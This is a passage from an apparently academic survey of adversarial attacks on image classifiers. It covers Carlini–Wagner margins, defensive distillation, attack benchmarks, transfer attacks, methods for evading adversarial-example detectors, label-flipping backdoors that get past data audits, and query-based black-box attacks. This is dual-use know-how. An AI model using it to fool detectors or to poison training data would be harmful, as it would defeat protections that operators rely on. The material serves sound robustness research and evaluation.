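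r² + c · max(6 − 4r, −κ).

While the second term is still falling, the best distance is r = 2c. With c = 0.5 the attack stops at a distance of 1, where the margin is still 2, and fails. With κ = 0 and any c of 0.75 or more, it stops at 1.5, exactly on the boundary. A larger c does not push it further, because beyond 1.5 only the distance term changes. Raising κ moves the stopping point:

| κ | Distance from the original | Margin at the end | Smallest c that gets there |
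|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 4.0 | −10 | 2.0 |

κ is therefore an overshoot that the attacker chooses in advance. At κ = 0 the attack uses the true cut-off, and at κ = 4 it behaves as if the cut-off were −4. If κ is so large that the attack never reaches it, and a budget ε limits the distance, the attacker simply gets the lowest margin within the budget, as in projected gradient descent.

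*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that when an attack uses κ = 0, any slight further change to the image may undo the misclassification. Saving the image changes it slightly, because the solver works with fractions and each pixel must be a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if rounding undoes the misclassification, try changing one pixel at a time to neighbouring values. This repair never failed in their experiments.

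The attacker has to search for c, because the right value differs between images. In tests on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary, because a large c makes the solver's first steps move quickly towards a misclassification regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is best. In 70% of cases it gave a distance within 5% of the best that any c achieved, and in 98% of cases within 30%. They find it with a binary search of 20 rounds, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps. The search adjusts c according only to whether the attack crossed the boundary, so it depends on knowing the cut-off.

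The solver varies a number w for each pixel and sets the pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1). This value always lies between 0 and 1, so the pixel stays in the valid range without a projection.

### Same cut-off, different surrogate

Carlini and Wagner also compared seven versions of f on 1,000 digit images. Two of them measure how far the target class scores below the highest-scoring other class, and differ only in whether they use logits or probabilities. Both reach zero at exactly the same images, where the two classes tie. With the tanh method and randomly chosen targets, the logit version succeeded every time, at a mean distance of 3.47, while the probability version succeeded only 44% of the time. The attacker knew the cut-off equally well in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the gradient.

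Probabilities hardly change while the network is confident. For one of the objectives affected by this, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, some 500,000 times larger. A weight c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the time the search approaches the boundary. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, always succeeded in the same test, but at a mean distance of 4.35, a quarter further than the logit version.

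Years later, *AttackBench* found a similar gap between two implementations of APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one implementation scored 36% for L2 changes and the other 96%, where 100% means matching the best known attack on every image. The weaker one used cross-entropy loss by default, while the stronger one used a ratio of differences between logits, which does not change when all the logits double. The implementations may also differ in other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

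### From a soft score to a hard step

A sigmoid is a smooth version of the step, and it shows how a soft objective turns into a hard one. For any score s and threshold τ, let

p(s) = σ( (τ − s)/T ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and T is a positive number called the temperature. If s is below τ, then (τ − s)/T grows without limit as T shrinks, and p tends to 1. If s is above τ, p tends to 0. At s = τ it is always ½. In the limit, p becomes the decision itself, equal to 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails.

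By the chain rule, the gradient of p with respect to the score has size

p(1 − p)/T.

Take a score of 7 and a threshold of 5:

| Temperature T | p at a score of 7 | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁵ |

At T = 0.1, the function already approximates the decision very closely, but it is almost useless for finding a direction. At T = 0.01, the gradient is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero.

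For a single input, the temperature T changes the gradient's length but not its direction. An attacker who rescales every step to a fixed length therefore follows the same path at any temperature, unless rounding reduces the gradient to zero. *AttackBench* reports that nearly all of its top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise separate its size from the step size.

When several inputs share a budget, T also affects how the attacker divides it among them. At T = 1, an input that scores 12 has a gradient about 115 times smaller than one that scores 7, so the attack concentrates on the input nearer the threshold. At T = 10, the two gradients are almost equal. As T grows further, maximising the sum of the p values becomes the same as minimising the sum of the scores, which is what the less successful spammer did with three messages.

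The sigmoid also has an exact meaning as a probability. Suppose the attacker doesn't know the threshold and believes that it follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve slightly heavier in the tails than the normal, with centre τ and scale T. The probability that the threshold is at most s is then σ((s − τ)/T), and the attack succeeds if the threshold is above s, with probability

1 − σ((s − τ)/T) = σ((τ − s)/T) = p(s).

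T measures the attacker's uncertainty about the threshold. With a centre of 5 and T = 1, lowering the score to 5 succeeds half the time. To succeed 95% of the time, the attacker must lower it to about 2.06, because the overshoot needed below the centre is T · log 19, or about 2.94T. An attacker who is certain of the threshold has T = 0 and needs no overshoot, but must get the direction from some other function.

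### A defence that removed the gradient

Defensive distillation makes a classifier's scores almost as hard as its decision. The defender trains a network with the logits divided by a temperature such as 100, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network in the same way, and then runs the second network without the division. The second network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate for the division. Without it, the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that most gradients round to zero. When Carlini and Wagner tested the defence on networks they had trained, distillation raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482.

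In the defence's original evaluation on handwritten digits, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut an attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits, succeeded on every image at a temperature of 100. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, they found almost no correlation between the temperature and how much their L2 attack had to change an image. The defence had left the decision boundary in place and removed only the signal that earlier attacks used to find it.

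For randomly chosen targets, distillation raised the mean L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The attacker had to change the images more, but the defence didn't stop any of these attacks. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which is a little harsh given their figures. Dividing the logits by 100 should restore the gradient, but for unexplained reasons the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, still failed after this correction.

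### Stopping at the boundary or using the whole budget

Biggio and colleagues, and later Biggio and Roli, argued that a realistic attacker aims for maximum confidence instead of minimum distance. Part of their argument was that tests should plot how accuracy falls as the attacker's budget grows, and they recommended using maximum-confidence attacks to do this.

*AttackBench*, whose authors include both Biggio and Roli, draws the same curves from minimum distances. It treats the two kinds of attack as ends of one trade-off, between a low margin and a small change, and puts both on the same scale by recording the smallest successful change that an attack finds for each image. For an attack with a fixed budget, an outer search looks for the smallest ε at which the attack still succeeds. Each trial of the search only has to check whether the margin went below zero.

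An attack's score on one model is then

ξ = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and A is the area under the attack's curve of accuracy against budget. A* is the same area for a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. ε₀ is the budget at which this best attack brings accuracy to zero. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, or 100%, and one that finds no successful change within ε₀ for any image scores 0.

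*AttackBench* tested 102 implementations with a limit of 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. These are the best attacks of each kind on CIFAR-10, averaged over five models:

| Distance | Best minimum-distance attack | Score | Time (s) | Best fixed-budget attack, with search over ε | Score | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 292 | PGD-ℓ0 | 66.7% | 545 |
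| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | 280 | APGD-ℓ1 | 90.9% | 892 |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | 278 | APGD | 92.9% | 709 |
| L∞ | PDPGD | 90.8% | 285 | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | 626 |

Except for L0, an attack designed to push the score as far as possible finds small changes about as well as attacks designed for that purpose, or better. It takes roughly two to three times as long, partly because of the search over ε. Carlini and Wagner had already reported a small gap on CIFAR-10 with random targets, where their L∞ attack needed a mean change of 0.013 and a simple repeated sign step with a search over ε needed 0.014.

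The choice between minimum-distance and fixed-budget attacks therefore matters less for testing a known model than the early dispute suggested. Minimum distances give the success rate at every budget, and a fixed-budget attack can find those distances by using the cut-off in an outer search over budgets. Computing time is a bigger concern. One library's version of APGD scored 26% for L1 changes, while the original scored 91%. *AttackBench* traced the difference to the library's default of five random starts instead of one. The extra starts used up the passes before the search could reach smaller budgets.

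None of the attacks scored 100%, so no single method reliably finds the nearest boundary, even when the attacker knows all the weights and the cut-off is exactly zero. *Adversarial Frontiers* therefore combines minimum-distance attacks into ensembles and keeps the smallest distance found. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the true distance, so the smallest one is the closest estimate.

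### Overshoot against a different model

*AttackBench* gives each attack full access to the target model. Overshoot is better justified when the attacker has only a substitute model, as in Biggio and colleagues' limited-knowledge setting, and hopes the result transfers to the target.

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect by varying κ. They trained two networks on separate halves of the same set of handwritten digits, built adversarial examples on the first and tried them on the second. The share that transferred rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20 and stayed close to 100% above that. When the second network was a distilled one, κ had to reach 40 before every example transferred. These values apply only to the networks in the experiment, because κ is measured in the first network's logits. A larger κ also requires a larger change to the image, so the experiment can't separate the effect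 of confidence from that of a larger perturbation.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives how much a change made on the substitute will affect the target. If the target's loss is roughly linear near the image, then an L2 change of length ε along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by

ε · ‖g‖ · R,

where g is the target's gradient and R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. R is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An attacker with the target itself would get the full ε‖g‖, so R is the fraction of the attack's effect that survives the transfer.

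The earlier example shows what this means for overshoot. Suppose that the substitute and the target both give an image a margin of 6, that both margins fall by 4 per unit along their own gradients, and that R is 0.6. An attack that stops at the substitute's boundary moves the image by 1.5. This lowers the target's margin by 1.5 × 4 × 0.6 = 3.6, leaving it at 2.4, and the target still gives the right label. To reach the target's boundary, the attacker must go 2.5 units, where the substitute's margin is −4. A κ just above 4 is therefore enough, and any less fails. In general, if the two models agree on the starting margin m and on the size of the gradient, the overshoot needed is

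κ = m(1/R − 1).

It is 0.67 for R = 0.9 and 14 for R = 0.3. If R is zero or negative, no overshoot helps, because the attack moves the image in a direction that has no effect on the target or makes it more confident. An attacker who can't see the target doesn't know R, so they face the same choice as a spammer who is unsure of τ.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* supports the formula's emphasis on direction. The researchers trained target and substitute classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten eights and nines, without querying the target. When two models' gradients were better aligned, attacks on them produced more similar perturbations, and an attack built on the substitute kept more of the effect it would have had if built on the target. Attacks built on simpler, more strongly regularised substitutes transferred better on average, even when the attacker had only a fifth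 as much data. The loss of these substitutes also varied less from one training sample to another, so a low point in the substitute's loss was more likely to be a low point in the target's. Attacks needed larger changes to get past these simpler models than past complex ones, where small changes often succeeded but didn't transfer to the target.

The study treats it as established that confident examples transfer better, and includes no minimum-distance attacks for comparison. Carlini and Wagner's experiment with κ tests overshoot more directly.

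In one case, small changes carried over for a different reason. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool with examples made for other classifiers. One tree in the study classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. L2 attacks alter nearly every pixel, and some of those changes will cross a tree's thresholds by accident. Forests were much harder to fool in the study's second experiment, on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 features to a program.

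More recent transfer attacks also look for places where the substitute's score is stable. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* had already linked poor transfer to local optima that shift when the training data change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes several attacks that search for flat optima, where moving the image slightly has little effect on the loss. One adds the size of the gradient to its objective to favor points where the gradient is small, and another estimates the loss's curvature for the same purpose. A flat optimum can help the attack succeed even if the target's whole score surface has shifted sideways, whereas overshoot protects against a target threshold that is lower than expected.

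## A classifier guarded by a detector of adversarial inputs

A defender who can't make a classifier hard to fool can add a second model, a detector, which examines each input for signs of tampering and rejects the suspicious ones. One altered image then has to meet two conditions. The classifier must output the attacker's target label t, and the detector's score must stay below its threshold. If m(x′) is the lead of the strongest other label over t, and s(x′) is the detector's score, the attacker needs

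m(x′) < 0 and s(x′) < τ, with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Every attacker knows the classifier's cut-off, a tie between two labels, but even one who has all the detector's weights may not know τ.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten detectors from seven recent papers and evaded all of them. Some had performed well only against weak attacks. One detector, a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. It caught 81% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, but also flagged 28% of clean images.

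An attacker who knows the detector can merge the two conditions into one function. For a detector network whose output D(x) is positive when it flags an image, Carlini and Wagner gave the classifier one extra label, "adversarial", with the logit

(D(x) + 1) · max Zᵢ(x).

When D(x) is positive, the extra label's logit exceeds every ordinary logit, provided the largest of them is positive, and the enlarged classifier outputs the extra label. When D(x) is negative, it outputs an ordinary label. The usual attack on the enlarged classifier therefore tries to fool the original classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Against a detector trained to separate clean digits from altered ones, it succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

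The same construction failed against a detector based on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. This detector runs the image through 30 randomised copies of the classifier, measures how much their outputs vary, and flags the image if the variation U(x) exceeds τ. Carlini and Wagner replaced D(x) with U(x) − τ in the attack, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. U(x) is computed from probabilities instead of logits, so no single penalty weight c worked throughout the search.

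Their second attempt did not use τ. It searched for an input that several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, would all classify as the target label, because copies that agree produce little variation. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 3.68 on digits, so having a gradient that the search could follow helped much more than knowing the threshold.

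Another detector in the study estimates how close an image's internal features are to those of training images with the same label. Here Carlini and Wagner penalised the suspicion score only while it was above the median for training images. An image at the median passes at any threshold that flags fewer than half of the training images, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the defender picked. On digits, the mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. Carlini and Wagner don't report how much smaller the changes could have been if the attack had stopped at the defender's actual threshold τ.

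### Why a weighted sum overspends

A common way to attack a detector is to add the two losses:

minimise L(x′) + λ s(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where L is the classifier's loss and λ sets the relative weight of the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that this sum can keep falling while the attack fails. If the detector's score is easy to lower, the search may push it far below the threshold and never change the label. They call this perturbation waste. It is the mistake of the spammer who spent a shared budget on one message and got none through.

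Suppose the lead m starts at 4, the detector's score s starts at 7, and τ is 5. One part of the change, a, lowers m by 2 per unit, and another part, b, lowers s by 2 per unit. The L2 budget is 2.5, so a² + b² can be at most 6.25. The attacker needs a above 2 and b above 1. Using m itself as the classifier's loss, minimising m + λs within the budget gives b = λa:

| λ | Lead m at the end | Detector score s at the end | Result |
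|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 5.56 | Target label, but flagged |
| 0.6 | −0.29 | 4.43 | Gets through |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 3.46 | Passes the detector, but without the target label |

Any λ between about 0.44 and 0.75 works here. Bryniarski and colleagues note that an attacker doesn't know the workable range in advance, and that λ has to suit the start of the search as well as the end. With a neural network, there may be no single value that suits both.

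By the proof from the spam filter, the attacker should instead minimize the detector score among the images within the budget that the classifier labels t. In the example, this means setting a just above 2 and spending the rest of the budget on b, which lowers s to almost 4. This image gets past the detector at every threshold where an attack within the budget can succeed. The attacker needs to know the classifier's cut-off, because overshooting it wastes budget, but does not need to know τ.

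### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues build this idea into projected gradient descent. Their selective version has no λ, and each round goes as follows:

1. Check which label the classifier gives the current image.
2. If it is not t, take a step that lowers the classifier's loss.
3. If it is t, take a step that lowers the detector's score.
4. Project the image back into the budget.

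They describe the method as never optimising against a condition that the image already meets, but their formula follows this rule only for the classifier. Once the classifier assigns the target label t, the search keeps lowering the detector score s even if s is already below the threshold τ. This is harmless for one image and a fixed budget.

A step on the classifier can undo the last step on the detector, since the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. If u is the gradient of the classifier's loss and v is the gradient of the detector's score, the attacker moves against

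u − (u·v / ‖v‖²) v, when the label is not t, and

v − (u·v / ‖u‖²) u, when it is.

The first of these is at right angles to v, so a small step along it hardly changes the detector's score. (The formula in the paper has the projections the wrong way round, which would only rescale the original gradients, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

For example, suppose the classifier's loss falls fastest along (1, 0) and the detector's score falls fastest along (−0.8, 0.6). One step of length 1 in each direction lowers both by only 0.2, because each step undoes most of the other's progress. The orthogonal steps, (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), together lower both by 0.6. Both pairs move the image in the same overall direction, so in this linear example the projection reduces the number of steps needed but not the size of the perturbation. The projection can also slow the search. If the detector's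 score fell fastest along (0.8, 0.6) instead, the plain steps would lower both by 1.8 and the orthogonal steps by only 0.6.

### Results on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- Honeypot trains deliberate weaknesses into the classifier and flags images whose internal activations match the pattern that these weaknesses produce.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to recognise attacks from the classifier's activations.
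- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed version of the image.
- The steganalysis detector borrows methods for finding hidden messages in images and looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

They tested the first three on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet, always with a random wrong label as the target. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the image that label and the detector's score is below τ. They report success rates with τ set to flag 5% and 50% of clean images. The 50% setting would make the system useless, but it is a severe test of the attack. The budgets are L∞ limits for pixel values between 0 and 1. The defenders' figures are the highest success rates from their own evaluations.

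| Detector | Defenders' figure | Attack | Budget 0.01, 5% flagged | Budget 0.01, 50% flagged | Budget 0.031, 5% flagged | Budget 0.031, 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Honeypot | 2% | Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| DLA | At most 13% | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| DLA | At most 13% | Selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
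| SID | At most 9% | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| SID | At most 9% | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

With the larger budget and a detector that flags 5% of clean images, almost every attack succeeds. With the smaller budget, the orthogonal version does better than the selective one against SID and Honeypot, but succeeds less than half as often against DLA. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the reversal. It would occur if the gradients pointed in similar directions more often than in opposing ones, but the paper doesn't report the angles between them.

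Neither attack uses the threshold τ, so none of the gain in the table comes from knowing it. The researchers apply τ only afterwards, to count how many finished images the detector would flag.

It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the new handling of gradients, because the defenders' figures come from their own attacks and Bryniarski and colleagues did not run a well-tuned weighted sum against the same four detectors. A matched comparison might have shown a much smaller gap.

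For attackers of the steganalysis detector, the main advantage may have been having any gradient at all. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018), which proposed the detector, argued that attackers could not apply gradient-based attacks to it directly because it used hand-made features and a statistical ensemble instead of a neural network. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the step that sorts pixel differences into bins with a smooth approximation, and the ensemble with a small neural network. Their result is therefore good evidence that the features can be fooled, but weaker evidence that the complete original detector can be.

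A more recent test suggests that λ can matter less than the theory implies. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and attacks it with a weighted sum at λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that the defence still handles correctly) stayed between 20.7% and 23.4% across the three values.

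### Training the detector against the attack

Defenders can use the new attacks to train better detectors. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) do this with RADAR, a method they present in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. They leave the classifier unchanged, so its accuracy on clean images stays the same. In each round of training, they run the orthogonal attack against the classifier and the current detector, then train the detector to tell the resulting images from clean ones.

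The experiments covered six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 50 ImageNet classes. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 16/255 (the L∞ budget), and any wrong label counted. Before the retraining, the detectors separated ordinary attacks from clean images perfectly, but the orthogonal and selective attacks succeeded 84% to 99% of the time on average when the detectors flagged 5% of clean images. After the retraining, no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time, and the rate was 0% for four of the six designs. The retraining used only the orthogonal attack, so the selective attack's failure suggests that the detectors had learned more than a single pattern.

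The results may still overstate the protection. Lapid and colleagues report that attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew. A good search would not do worse with a larger budget, because every image within a small budget is also within a larger one. At other budgets, success reached 17% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If those budgets were smaller, as the trend suggests, an attacker with the full 16/255 could submit the same images and succeed more often than the reported 6%.

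The attack's loss also levelled off after a few rounds at a much higher value than before. Lapid and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but a search stuck on an uninformative gradient would look the same, as it did with defensive distillation. Their step size of 0.03 is nearly half the budget, which is coarse for an attack that must balance two conditions.

No independent attack on RADAR seems to have appeared, and there is good reason to want one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen defences whose designers had all tried attacks adapted to the defence. Newer detectors do not always follow RADAR's training method. *GraphRectify* (2026) trains its detector on attacks against the classifier alone and keeps detector-aware attacks for the final evaluation.

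### When the detector's threshold is unknown

An attacker who knows τ can stop as soon as the image passes the detector. In the earlier example, with τ at 5, a distance just over 2.24 is enough, and the image ends with a score just under 5. If the defender then lowers τ to 4.5, the detector flags this image. If the attacker had used the full distance of 2.5, the image would have a score close to 4 and would still pass. Stopping early changes the image less, but it relies on the attacker having accurate information about τ.

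A detail of the selective rule determines whether an attack is exposed to this. Lapid and colleagues restate the rule with a second check, so that the search tries to lower the detector's score only while the detector still flags the image. This version uses τ and, as written, should stop lowering the score just below that threshold. Before the retraining, however, nearly all of their altered images scored lower than nearly all clean ones, so the attack had gone far below the threshold, perhaps because its steps were so large.

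Attackers with no access to the detector need to overshoot for a similar reason. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of one detector on separate halves of the data and attacked the second with images built to fool the first. On handwritten digits, images that only just fooled the first copy fooled the second 84% of the time. Aiming for higher confidence raised this to 98% but increased the mean change to the image by 28%.

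### One false positive rate or all of them

An operator has to choose a single threshold for a detector, so testing it at one false positive rate is useful in practice. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of clean images, and preferably the whole ROC curve. *Learning to Verify* (2026) sets its detector to flag 5% of clean images and attacks each competing detector using that detector's own score.

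Reporting success at a single false positive rate can hide large differences between attacks. Against Honeypot with a budget of 0.01, the selective and orthogonal attacks both succeed almost every time when the detector flags 5% of clean images. When it flags 50%, the selective attack succeeds half the time and the orthogonal attack 93% of the time. Many of the selective attack's images had scores low enough to pass the 5% threshold but not the 50% threshold.

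To sweep the threshold τ, a tester can either make one set of altered images and count how many pass at each value, or rerun the attack for every value. The results are the same if the attack always finds the lowest detector score among images with the target label. They can be very different if the attack stops at a known threshold. Suppose the attack was run with τ = 5 and stopped when each image scored 4.99. Lowering τ to 4.9 then raises the measured detection rate from 0% to 100%, although a new attack aimed at 4.9 might succeed just as often. Anyone who draws a ROC curve from a single set of images should therefore check that the attack kept lowering the score after the images passed.

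The evasion rate also depends on which images the tester counts. *A Few Large Shifts* distinguishes the share of misclassified images that evade the detector from the share of all images that are both misclassified and undetected. The second rate describes the protection that the whole system gives, rather than the detector alone. If an attack changes the label of 40% of images and the detector misses 90% of those, the first rate is 90% and the second is 36%.

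The area under the ROC curve averages the detection rate over every false positive rate, including ones that no operator would accept. A detector might catch no attacks when its threshold is set to flag less than 5% of clean images, and every attack when it is set to flag more. Its area would be 0.95, but it would be useless to an operator who can tolerate flagging only 1% of clean images.

### A sweep over τ for training labels

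*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) gives an example of a better area producing a worse outcome. The attacker targets the training data rather than the inputs to a finished classifier, and changes some of the labels but not the images. This creates a backdoor, meaning that the trained model works normally until an image contains a certain pattern, the trigger, and then outputs the attacker's label. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made a model classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer.

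The defender audits the labels before training by scoring how suspicious each one is and deleting the images with the highest scores. For a dog-to-cat backdoor attack, one audit had a slightly larger area under the curve than another, 0.959 against 0.951. But when each audit deleted the same number of images, about 5% of the data, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after the first audit and 26% after the second. Only the images with the most suspicious labels were deleted, so the ranking of the rest had no effect on the result, although it determines most of the area under the curve.

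Dey and Islam then consider an attacker who knows the audit and its threshold. One of their audits compares each image with its 20 nearest neighbours, and the score is the share of neighbours with a different label. The defender deletes every label that scores above τ. The attacker chooses a set S of N labels to flip:

maximise Σ margin(i), summed over i in S, subject to |S| = N and score(i) ≤ τ for every i in S.

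Here margin(i) is the original attack's estimate of how much flipping label i would help the backdoor. The attacker can solve this exactly by ruling out every flip that scores above τ and taking the N most useful of the rest. But nearby flips make one another look normal, so Dey and Islam repeat the selection three times.

They sweep τ from 1.0 down to 0.1 and choose a new set of flips at each value. At 1.0 the limit has no effect, because a share can't exceed 1. How much room the attacker has below that depends on the two classes. The table counts the images that could take the new label without exceeding τ:

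| Change of label | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 1,164 | 527 | 265 |
| Cat to dog | 1,223 | 314 | 82 |
| Truck to deer | 8 | 0 | 0 |

For trucks and deer, the backdoor's success rate falls from 99.9% without a limit to 1.7% at τ = 0.9 and 0.2% at τ = 0.5, close to the 0.1% of a model trained on clean labels. For dogs and cats, it declines gradually. The steep drop for trucks and deer may not be typical, because 29 of the 90 pairs of classes have a count of zero at τ = 0.5, and Dey and Islam trained models for only one of those 29. Their attacker also can't choose the new labels, and one that could might succeed more often at every τ.

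Knowing τ is valuable to this attacker even though the search is exact. An altered image either gets the target label or doesn't, and once it does, the best use of the remaining budget is to lower the detector's score. Flipped labels, however, vary in usefulness, and the most useful flips may be among the most suspicious. An attacker who chose only the least suspicious flips could end up with a set that passes any audit but installs a weak backdoor.

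A wrong guess about τ in either direction hurts the attacker. An attacker who expects 0.5 when the real threshold is 0.9 leaves most of the available dog-to-cat flips unused, since only 265 of the 1,164 images qualify at 0.5. One who expects 0.9 when the threshold is 0.5 risks losing every flip that scores between 0.5 and 0.9.

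## Scores, partial scores and bare labels from an image classification service

Attackers who can't copy a model can still send it images and read the replies. The attack depends on whether the service returns scores for every label, scores for the top few, or only the winning label. As before, s(x) is the correct label's margin, and the attacker wants to push it below the threshold of 0, where two labels tie. The spam filter examples still use the filter's own score and its threshold of 5.

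### What one answer reveals

Suppose a model has d features and a linear score, s(x) = w·x + b. An attacker can learn the score of every possible input with d + 1 queries, one at any input x₀ and one for each feature, with only that feature raised by 1. Raising feature i changes the score by exactly wᵢ, and once the attacker has all the weights, the score at x₀ gives b. For the spam filter with weights (3, 4), the three queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return scores of 0, 3 and 4, which are enough to work out every other score but not the filter's threshold.

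A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If the attacker thinks the answer will be yes with probability p, it carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average,

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.47 at p = 0.1. The attacker therefore learns most by asking questions that could go either way. If the boundary crosses a line somewhere within a stretch of 10 units, a query at the midpoint halves the stretch, and ten answers narrow it to 10/2¹⁰, or just under 0.01. With a linear score, two score queries on the same line would locate the crossing exactly.

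Neural networks are roughly linear only over short distances, so an attacker has to measure the gradient again as the image changes. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, calculate that measuring a single gradient for a 299 × 299 photograph would take 536,406 queries, with one query above and one below each colour value. Practical attacks use a much rougher estimate.

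### Estimating a gradient from scores

Ilyas and colleagues use natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. If P(x) is the probability that the service returns for the attacker's target label, each estimate works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u, with every entry from a standard normal distribution.
2. Query the two images x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small.
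3. Multiply u by the difference between the two probabilities.
4. Repeat for n directions, average the results and divide by 2σ.

As a formula, the estimate is

g = (1/2nσ) Σ [ P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ.

To see why this works, suppose P is linear near x with gradient w. Each bracket is then 2σ(w·uᵢ), so each direction contributes (w·uᵢ)uᵢ, which averages to w over random directions.

Ilyas and colleagues use 50 queries per estimate, in 25 pairs that each test one random direction. The attack then uses the sign of each estimate to take a step of projected gradient descent. With 25 random directions among 268,203 colour values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01. The estimate is therefore almost at right angles to the gradient, but on average it points slightly in the right direction. Over hundreds of steps, the progress adds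 up and the random errors mostly cancel.

### Random search with squares

An attacker with scores can also do without the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes random changes to the image and keeps those that lower the margin s. For an L∞ budget ε, it starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with every colour value raised or lowered by ε. In each round it then picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour. The squares shrink as the search goes on. The attack uses the decision threshold only as a stopping rule, ending as soon as the label changes.

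With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on every correctly classified test image against the network ResNet-50, with a median of 11 queries and an average of 73. When Andriushchenko and colleagues altered the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs instead of a square patch, the average rose to 401. As a partial explanation, they note that an image network begins by applying small square filters, and that a square patch completely covers more of these filters than any other shape of the same area.

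Against another network, VGG-16, the median successful attack took one query, so the opening stripes alone were enough in at least half of the successes. An attacker who saw only labels could have submitted the same stripes. Some of the attack's speed therefore comes from knowing what makes image networks misclassify rather than from the scores.

Scores can be more useful to an attacker than full access to the model if the model's gradients are misleading. On handwritten digits, one network trained to resist small L∞ changes classified 36% of images correctly after an L2 attack by projected gradient descent with 100 restarts. The Square Attack, which uses only scores, reduced this to 2.4% with the same L2 limit of 2.5, in a single run with 10,000 queries.

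### Fewer scores, then none

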